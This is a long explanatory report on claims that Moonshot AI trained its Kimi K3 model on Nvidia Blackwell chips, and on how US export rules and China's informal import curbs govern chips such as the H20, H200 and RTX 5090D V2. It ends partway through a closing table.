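# Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 and China's own import restrictions on Nvidia chips

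## Moonshot, Kimi K3 and the two governments' limits on Nvidia chips

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that develops the Kimi language models, launched its largest model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. On 29 July, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the company had trained K3 partly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and had "circumvented both U.S. export and Chinese import controls" to get computing power. The article relied on the subscription news outlet The Information, which cited three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

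The American part of that claim refers to published regulations, but Tom's Hardware cited no rule for the Chinese part, writing only that Chinese policies block the import of Blackwell chips. Accounts of the hardware also differ. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had written a week earlier that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used others in Thailand. According to The Next Web's summary, Bloomberg reported a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud.

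### The company and the model

According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), the start-up Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, and its backers include the Chinese technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. Its president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum earlier in the year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", so it had concentrated on research and efficiency.

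K3 is nonetheless very large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that together make up the model. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a "mixture of experts" design, in which the model contains 896 sub-networks but uses only 16 for any given piece of text. About 104 billion parameters are therefore active at one time, according to the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot published the full set of parameters, known as the weights, on 27 July, the deadline it had set. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model.

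Moonshot itself said K3 trailed two American models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 came close enough to them that its hardware became a political question in Washington.

### Accelerators, servers and racks

An AI accelerator, also called an AI chip or GPU, is a processor for the large matrix calculations that language models need. One of its two uses is training, in which the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. This cycle repeats over vast amounts of text. The work is too much for one chip, so engineers divide it among thousands, which have to exchange results in every cycle before continuing.

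Inference means running the finished model for users. It does not change the model's parameters, and a company can split it among separate groups of chips in different cities, each handling a share of the questions. Training is much harder to split this way.

How the chips connect therefore matters almost as much as how fast they are. The usual unit is a server with eight accelerators, and Nvidia sells Blackwell chips on a board of eight under the name HGX. The GB300 NVL72 is a larger unit, a liquid-cooled rack that joins 72 Blackwell Ultra accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors, according to Nvidia's product page. Very fast links connect the chips inside each unit, and a slower network connects the units. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, K2, on eight-chip servers with an older Nvidia chip, the H800, according to InfoQ (2025).

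Eight chips often don't have enough memory to run K3. Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte per parameter, so 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory between them, so K3 would have to run on several such servers or a larger linked system. Moonshot recommends systems of 64 or more closely linked accelerators. Tom's Hardware reported this as 64 of Nvidia's H20 chips, but Moonshot's post names no chip in that recommendation.

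Mixture-of-experts models put especially heavy demands on the links between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each piece of text has to travel to the right ones. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulates K3 inference under 192 combinations of server layout, network settings and ways of dividing up the model. In these simulations, communication between chips took 89 per cent of the completion time on average. The fastest combination finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55 seconds. The study covers only inference, but training involves the same traffic and also requires the chips to exchange corrections.

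Nvidia has used an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to advertise its server racks. ARY News' *Nvidia servers speed up AI models from China's Moonshoot AI* (2025) reported Nvidia's claim that its 72-chip system improved the model's performance tenfold over the previous generation of servers. This is Nvidia's own figure, and it combines the gains from newer chips with those from better links between them.

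The Information's sources said that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese firms, that neither firm had enough, and that Moonshot had to work out how to join eight-chip servers across sites. A company with free access to the chip market would have little reason to train a model that way.

### What the United States allows

Most of the accelerators in the dispute belong to two Nvidia generations, Hopper and the newer Blackwell. The H200 is a full-strength Hopper chip, and the H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) rates the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20. It also describes the H200 as well suited to large-scale training, though it ranks below Blackwell.

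Washington began to control sales of such chips to China in October 2022, under President Joe Biden, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The rules have changed several times since. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to the Hudson Institute. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, Fortune (2025) reported. The US government was to receive a quarter of the revenue. Trump said the deal did not include Blackwell or its successor, Rubin, according to DW.

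The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, turned the announcement into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then the agency had applied a presumption of denial, which means that it refused a licence unless the applicant could show good reason for an exception. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip falls below two thresholds:

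- a "total processing performance" of 21,000, a score that multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on;
- a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its memory.

The H200 passes both tests. The exporter must also certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to a CNBC report that TrendForce cites. The Financial Times gave a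 higher ceiling of 100,000, according to *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026).

The presumption of denial still applies to all chips above the thresholds, including the B200, B300 and GB300. It also applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad, even for H200s. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a US licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips at a subsidiary in Malaysia.

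In November 2023 the bureau introduced the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms, wherever they operate. The Biden administration incorporated part of it into a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, and some companies believed that their foreign subsidiaries no longer needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 the bureau said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied. Legitimate data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

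It is debatable how much the guidance changed. Lawyers told Howard Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that it clarified an old rule more than it created a new one. China's Ministry of Commerce attacked it as an abuse of export controls. If an unnamed source's estimate, repeated by Tom's Hardware, is right, hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had gone to Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China, so the gap in practice had been large.

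The guidance deals with the supply of chips to Chinese companies. Renting time on chips in someone else's data centre is a separate matter, and the US rule on remote access dates only from November 2026. Any use of Blackwell chips in Thailand may have been lawful under US regulations when Moonshot trained K3, as OODA Loop noted in its summary of The Information's report.

### The same chips under Chinese limits

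China restricts some Nvidia chips that Washington permits. The RTX 5090D V2 is a gaming card that Nvidia designed to satisfy US export rules, and Chinese AI developers had bought it as a substitute for stronger hardware. Chinese customs added it to a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The Financial Times cited a document and two unnamed people. Asia Times reported that the card, which uses the Blackwell design, had been permitted since August 2025, and that Beijing was also urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H200 and H20.

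Seven months after Trump's announcement, Beijing had still not let companies buy the H200 because it wanted to protect domestic chipmakers, according to Qianer Liu's article in The Information, *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount*.

| Chip | Class | US position, July 2026 | Chinese position, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, weakened for China | Sales possible again since July 2025 | No formal import ban, according to Tom's Hardware; officials urge companies to buy domestic chips |
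| H200 | Hopper, full strength | Case-by-case licences for approved buyers | Purchases held back; limited approvals planned |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell, usually eight to a server | Licence required, with a presumption of denial | Import blocked, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites no rule |
| GB300 | Blackwell, 72 to a rack in the NVL72 | Licence required, with a presumption of denial | As for the B200 and B300 |
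| RTX 5090D V2 | Blackwell gaming card, weakened for China | Designed to comply with export rules | On the customs ban list since 15 May 2026, according to the Financial Times |

Beijing has refused the H200 and the gaming card, which Nvidia could lawfully ship. It is much harder to observe whether China would refuse the B200 or GB300, because the US ban should keep those chips from lawfully reaching Chinese customs.

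### Why Beijing's aims pull against each other

The Chinese government wants its technology companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chip designers. It also wants Chinese models that can compete with American ones. Two days after K3's launch, Beijing's city government celebrated the model in a notice on its English website, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The notice attributed the model's gains to its architecture, training methods and data, and did not mention chips.

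Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said that developers of China's top models still depend on Nvidia hardware to train them, Tom's Hardware reported. An anonymous researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training a leading model on domestic chips was difficult or impossible. According to Goel, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies increasingly run their models on domestic chips, but most still train them on Nvidia's.

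None of this proves that Moonshot needed Blackwell chips to build K3. The company reports that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did, which lends some support to Yutong Zhang's remark that scarcity pushed its researchers towards better methods. Even so, two of The Information's sources said Moonshot was already looking for more Blackwell chips for a larger successor, K4.

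In July, Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) relayed a report that Chinese officials would let the largest AI companies import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, compared with the 750,000 that ten American licences would allow at 75,000 chips each. The companies were to use the imported chips only for training and run their finished models on Chinese processors. This makes sense only if officials accept that domestic chips cannot yet meet the demand for training. The reported plan made no provision for Blackwell chips.

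## How China restricts imports of Nvidia chips

As far as outsiders can tell, no Chinese agency has published a list of the Nvidia chips that companies may not import. Instead, officials instruct companies in meetings and letters, give orders to customs, keep a customs list of banned goods, and bar certain buyers from using any foreign chips. Most public information about these measures comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times or The Information.

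Four government bodies appear in the reports. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, issued most of the known instructions to technology companies. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry, and the General Administration of Customs controls the border.

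| Instrument | Who issues it | Who has to follow it | Public text | How a company learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in meetings and letters | Mainly the CAC, sometimes with the planning commission and the industry ministry | The companies that officials contact, mostly large technology groups | None known | Officials summon it or write to it |
| Orders to customs | Customs authorities | Anyone bringing the chip into mainland China | None known | From a customs agent or a customs notice |
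| Customs list of banned goods | Customs authorities | Every importer of the listed product | None known, though the Financial Times has seen a document | Reportedly, customs notifies manufacturers |
| Bans for particular buyers | Regulators that Reuters' sources did not identify | New data centres with state funding | None known | Regulators give orders to the project |

### Questions and letters about the H20

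Chinese officials were steering companies away from Nvidia before 2025. *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that regulators had issued guidance against the H20, then the most powerful chip Nvidia could sell in China. The government also told data centres to buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese manufacturers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. Companies kept buying the H20 anyway, and Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales to China in one quarter in early 2025, before the American ban that April.

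The pressure grew after Washington lifted that ban in July. On 15 July the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, and the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry began working together to reduce H20 purchases.

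The CAC's only public action came on 31 July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" functions that it said American experts had described in the company's chips. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the announcement in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control.

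Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a commentary on Chinese technology policy, traces the formal summons to articles in three Chinese statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. These articles let regulators summon a company when they find a significant security risk, and the company must then fix the problem. Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, and Nvidia's summons did not ban anyone from buying the H20.

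Officials were meanwhile talking to Nvidia's customers in private. On 12 August three news organisations gave three accounts of those conversations:

- Reuters reported that the CAC and other agencies had called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and smaller firms to ask why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy Chinese ones. Its sources said that officials had not ordered the companies to stop, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*.
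- Bloomberg described letters to a range of firms that discouraged the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Its sources said the letters were not an outright ban, according to Gulf Times' *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025).
- The Information reported that the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend Nvidia purchases altogether, at a meeting with more than a dozen companies.

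All three accounts could be accurate if officials told different companies different things, or if people understood the same meeting differently. The Financial Times later gave an account closer to The Information's. It reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to place no new H20 orders until a national security review was over, and that the planning commission had separately asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Notebookcheck called the CAC's message "window guidance", the usual Chinese term for an informal instruction that a regulator expects companies to follow.

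The companies largely followed it. Reuters later wrote that Beijing had effectively blocked H20 sales from around August, and Nvidia said its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent in 2022 to zero.

It is less clear what would have happened to a company that refused. Engadget mentioned "substantial fines" from the CAC but did not say what offence they would punish. Geopolitechs found fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in the Cybersecurity Law. Those fines are for suppliers that leave security flaws unrepaired, so they would not apply to a customer that buys a supplier's chips.

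Companies probably learn more from the case of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The CAC opened a formal cybersecurity review of Micron in March 2023 and announced in May that the company had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and Geopolitechs notes that many companies outside the ban also became wary of Micron. Companies that remember this may well drop a supplier before being ordered to.

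### The order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D

In September the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had also designed this chip, a workstation chip that can be used for AI, to stay within the US limits. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them.

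The Financial Times first reported the instruction on 17 September, and Bloomberg confirmed it the same day through its own sources, so the evidence for it is better than for most of the others. There are signs that companies obeyed. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* reports that they told their suppliers to stop all work on the chip. Techzine's *China bans big tech companies from buying Nvidia chips* quotes an executive at one of the companies, who told the Financial Times that the message was "now loud and clear".

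It is not clear how many of Nvidia's chip models the order covered. The Financial Times first wrote that companies had to stop buying all Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Three weeks later the newspaper again described the September order as covering "all Nvidia products". The order may forbid only one workstation chip, or it may forbid every accelerator Nvidia makes, including Blackwell.

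### Checks at the ports

According to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, Chinese customs did little to stop AI chips before the autumn of 2025 as long as the importer paid the duties, even if the chips had been exported in breach of US rules. The newspaper had estimated that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips into China in the three months from May.

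In October it reported that customs had sent teams to major ports to inspect chip shipments, in co-ordination with the CAC. Three people said the inspections began with the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D and were meant to check that companies had stopped ordering them. Two of the three said some officials were also looking into whether companies had made false declarations about earlier chip imports. Customs did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Steps Up Customs Crackdown on Nvidia AI Chips*.

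One person added that the checks had since widened to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled hardware that the US does not allow China to have. If so, Chinese customs officers were also looking for Blackwell servers. Tom's Hardware, in *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*, expected the sweep to hurt the trade in reused boards with older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100. Only one source described the wider checks, however. A false declaration would give customs a reason to act on any chip, but the Financial Times did not report what an officer should do with a Blackwell server whose owner had declared it correctly and paid the duty.

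### The ban in state-funded data centres

On 5 November 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had told new data-centre projects with any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two people (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, The Jakarta Post, 2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

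This guidance restricts what a buyer may install, so it also covers chips already in the country. It could affect many buyers, because most Chinese data centres were built with some public money. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021. One of the sources said a private company that had planned to use Nvidia chips in a project in a north-western province had already suspended the project.

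The sources did not identify the agency behind the guidance or know whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The guidance would affect a company that rents computing power, as Moonshot reportedly did, only indirectly, and only if the data centre's owner had taken state money for a recent project.

### Three answers on the H200 in one month

After Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Chinese companies ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, for a total of some $54 billion. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, and Beijing had not yet said whether it would allow the imports.

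China first responded by telling companies in early January 2026 to pause H200 purchases while officials considered requiring each buyer to buy some Chinese chips as well, The Information reported. On 8 January, Bloomberg reported that China could approve the chip for commercial use within the quarter, but that the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies would remain barred. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) follows these changes week by week.

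On 13 January, the US Commerce Department announced that it would consider exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The same day, Chinese officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless it was necessary. Customs authorities told customs agents that week that the H200 was "not permitted" to enter China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Reuters did not specify whether these agents were border officers or private firms that clear goods for importers. One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

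MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) reported that server makers and technology companies were understood to have received a customs notice telling them to halt imports. Neither customs nor any recipient has published such a notice. Officials did not define "necessary", though The Information mentioned university research as an example. Reuters' sources did not know whether the ban was formal or temporary, and Reuters could not establish whether it applied to existing orders.

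Two weeks later, Reuters reported in *China Approves Import of First Batch of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026), citing two people, that China had approved the import of several hundred thousand H200s during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that most were for three internet companies. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) named the companies as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. When a reporter asked about the approvals on 29 January, the spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs neither confirmed nor denied them and referred the question to the "competent authorities".

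The approvals did not lead to deliveries. On 24 February, a US export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Two days later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company did not know whether China would allow any imports, as Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*.

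In the spring, US Commerce Secretary Lutnick blamed Beijing for the lack of H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. commerce secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026). Nvidia had by then announced that it held orders and export licences for several Chinese customers. Both statements can be true, because a buyer can have an order and an American licence and still lack Beijing's permission. In July, a senior US official confirmed that H200 shipments had begun, in very small numbers, according to Financial News' *U.S. Commerce Department Says Only Tiny Number of NVIDIA H200 Chips* (2026).

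### The gaming card on the customs list

The listing of the RTX 5090D V2 on 15 May 2026 is the closest China has come to a conventional import ban, because it covers a named product and applies to every importer. Because of the document the Financial Times cited, the evidence for it is also stronger than for any other measure since the CAC's summons.

The legal form of China's restriction on Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 is uncertain. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* described it as a refusal to grant import permits, which is not quite the same as putting the card on a list of banned goods. The article added that customs had published no notice and given no legal basis. Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* cited market rumours that Chinese motherboard makers learned of the restriction when customs told them it would not process the card.

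China's restriction on the Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 is hard to confirm from outside the country. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, titles its entry *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026) and dates the measure from 20 May, when the press reported it. The Financial Times gives a date five days earlier.

### The reasons for the restrictions

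Security is the only reason a Chinese agency has publicly given for acting against an Nvidia AI chip. The worry has some basis, since American lawmakers introduced a bill in 2025 to make advanced chips report their location, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same idea that July. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were also concerned that Nvidia was asking customers for material to pass to the US government for review, which could include data about the customers' own clients.

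Security concerns would explain why the guidance on the H20 was strictest for government work, and why officials planned to keep the H200 away from the military and state-owned companies. But officials also asked private companies what was wrong with Chinese chips, and considered making H200 buyers buy a quota of them. Security concerns don't explain either step.

These steps make more sense as a way to create demand for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers. According to unnamed sources, officials have said so in private. The Financial Times reported that by autumn 2025 senior officials had concluded that Chinese chips could match the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Investors also expected Chinese designers to benefit, and Cambricon's shares rose by 20 per cent, the daily limit, when news of the H20 letters came out.

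Lutnick said Beijing was trying to keep companies' investment "focused on their own domestic industry", and Trump said in May 2026 that China had "decided not" to approve purchases because it wanted to develop its own technology, according to Oninvest's *China blacklisted another Nvidia gaming chip during Huang's visit*. Both were describing another government's motives and had a reason to blame Beijing for the missing sales. Chinese industry was not united behind a block. Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that a reasonable flow of high-end computing power would help AI research, as Ni and Wen (2026) reported in an article on the H200's prospects.

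The third explanation, that China is bargaining with Washington, is entirely inferred. DW (2026) quoted two analysts on the January block. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group said Beijing wanted larger concessions on technology controls in time for Trump's visit, then planned for April. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said Beijing saw the US as desperate to sell AI chips and thought it could use this to win concessions.

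The wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains more of Beijing's decisions than bargaining with Washington does, although Beijing may also have timed some of them to send a message. Officials discouraged H200 purchases on the day Washington opened the way for them, approved some during Huang's visit, and banned the gaming card while Trump and Huang were in Beijing. But the block on the H200 outlasted the May summit, and no report describes an American concession that Beijing received for lifting it.

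Chinese regulators were already discouraging purchases of the H20 ten months before Lutnick's "addicted" remark, so the remark probably did no more than speed up an existing policy.

### What informal rules do for Beijing and to companies

Unpublished instructions are easy to change. In January 2026, officials went from a pause to a near-ban to approving several hundred thousand chips in about three weeks, without repealing a regulation or publicly explaining the changes. The wording is also vague, and as long as "necessary" is undefined, officials can approve more chips when Chinese AI models fall behind and fewer when domestic chips improve. The Decoder thought the ambiguity was probably deliberate for this reason.

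Williams points out in *Nvidia H200 China purchases face new Beijing limits* that approval at officials' discretion can be slower and less predictable than a published rule, and that officials can tighten it without announcing anything. This makes it hard for a company planning a data centre to know which chips to design for.

The uncertainty also affected the terms of sale. Nvidia was asking Chinese customers to pay for H200s in full upfront, with no right to cancel, according to a Reuters report that Ni and Wen cite. The Information reported that some Chinese server makers had already placed nonrefundable orders. Nvidia disputed this and said it did not take payment for undelivered orders. If The Information was right, those server makers had committed money to chips that customs then refused to admit.

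Informal instructions also make it hard to tell afterwards whether a company broke a rule. Outsiders usually have only press accounts of an instruction, and in August and September 2025 these disagreed on whether officials had forbidden anything and which chips they meant.

### Where Blackwell data-centre chips fit in

Most of the chips that Beijing has restricted by name, such as the H200 and the gaming card, are ones that Washington allows or was about to allow. The known exception is the guidance for state-funded data centres, which Reuters' sources said covered the Blackwell B200 as well as the H20 and H200. At the time, the US barred the B200 and H200 from China, but Reuters noted that both were widely available there on the grey market, so officials had a practical reason to include them. The guidance limits what certain projects may install but does not forbid importing a B200. No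 known Chinese measure names the B300 or GB300.

Two broader measures could apply to all of these chips without naming them. One is the planning commission's request in the summer of 2025 that companies buy no Nvidia chips. That request cannot still have applied to everyone in January 2026, when Beijing approved H200 purchases. The other is the customs inspection of all advanced chips, which one person described to the Financial Times. Neither measure has a public text. There is no report that Beijing has approved an import of Blackwell data-centre chips, as it did for the H200.

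## How Beijing rations the H200

The H200 is the only restricted Nvidia chip for which journalists have described a way to get Beijing's permission. On 8 July 2026, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI developer DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy a limited number. The report relied on two unnamed people, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A day later, Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) in the South China Morning Post cited the newspaper's own source as saying that selected companies, including Alibaba, would be able to buy the chip.

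No Chinese agency has confirmed the plan. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said only that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technology.

### From application to delivery

Taken together, the press reports describe five steps:

1. The seller gets a US licence to export H200s to a particular Chinese buyer.
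2. The buyer tells Chinese officials how many chips it wants and why. It also has to explain why a Chinese chip would not do.
3. The National Development and Reform Commission decides on each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.
4. The buyer brings the approved chips through mainland customs. It may send the rest of its American allowance to Hong Kong.
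5. The buyer trains models on the H200s and runs the finished models on Chinese processors.

The first two steps may happen in either order. No report describes an application form, a deadline or the criteria that officials use.

Accounts differ on how strict the last step is. According to Trivium China's summary, companies had to use the imported chips only for training. A later Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), described the condition more loosely, as a wish that companies "prioritise" Chinese processors for inference. The strict version would be hard to enforce because a company can switch an H200 server between training and inference by loading different software. Officials would have to look inside the company's data centres to know which it was doing.

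The Information's sources said soaring demand for AI processors had helped persuade the authorities to allow some purchases. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the plan was a "middle-ground solution" to relieve the shortage of training chips while Chinese designers caught up. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, said domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon.

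Beijing had reportedly agreed to let H200s in at least once before. In January, Reuters' sources spoke of several hundred thousand chips for three internet companies, but Nvidia still had no H200 revenue from China in May. The July plan was smaller, at perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials had not yet settled on a total. A single data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell chips, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

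### The American allowance: 75,000 or 100,000?

The best evidence on how many chips Chinese companies may buy under US rules comes from government records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026. Sellers had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

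J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that the bureau approved 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026, for 879,868 chips in all. That total includes both the H200 and the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Nvidia had asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone.

These records help settle the limit per buyer, which CNBC had reported as 75,000 chips and the Financial Times as 100,000. According to the committee's summary, the bureau approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba, which matches CNBC's figure. It approved exactly twice as many, 150,000, for Tencent's group, so the limit may apply to each licence or legal entity rather than to the whole group. The bureau approved a total of 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

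None of the four figures matches the Financial Times' 100,000. The newspaper may have counted later approvals. The records stop in May, and Li (2026) reported in July that Washington was licensing more buyers, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. For the period up to May, 75,000 is the better-supported number.

### How many chips reached the mainland

On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that Kessler was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

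Five weeks later, the Financial Times reported, citing two people, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. A few other companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November, one person told Reuters that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months. Three people said small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

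Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. That is enough for serious training work, and half as many chips as in the cluster that Alibaba reportedly supplied to Moonshot. But it is only about 13 per cent of a 75,000-chip US licence, and less than 7 per cent of the 150,000 chips that Washington approved for Tencent's group. The ByteDance and Tencent deliveries together were a tenth of the 200,000 chips that Beijing was reportedly considering. If "several" companies means five, total deliveries by November were about a quarter of that 200,000.

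The equal shares are odd because each company has to justify its own request, and Tencent and ByteDance probably did not need exactly the same number of chips. Officials may have set a standard first batch and planned to decide on the rest later, though no source has said so.

### Why so many chips are in Hong Kong

The Financial Times also reported that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland, to support domestic chipmakers. Regulators told companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

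Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, so a chip delivered there has not entered the mainland. US export rules nevertheless treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a company can take delivery of H200s there under an American licence for China without importing them into the mainland. In principle, engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou could then train models on those chips remotely, while mainland data centres kept buying from Huawei.

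Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to power the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so one company's 100,000 chips would draw up to 70 megawatts, and 600,000 would draw up to 420 megawatts. Processors, network equipment and cooling would add much more. A company would also want its chips close together for training, so it would need much of that power at one site in a crowded city.

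Most of the chips appear to be in storage. On 6 November, Reuters reported, citing two people, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes. The planning commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The Financial Times reported that Beijing wants the stock of chips to stay outside the mainland, whereas Reuters' sources said the chips were waiting to enter it. Companies may have accepted delivery in Hong Kong hoping that officials would later let them in.

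The table compares the main figures with the total that Beijing was reportedly considering.

| Chips | Number | Compared with 200,000 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested in US licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,444,160, including AMD chips | 17 times | US government records |
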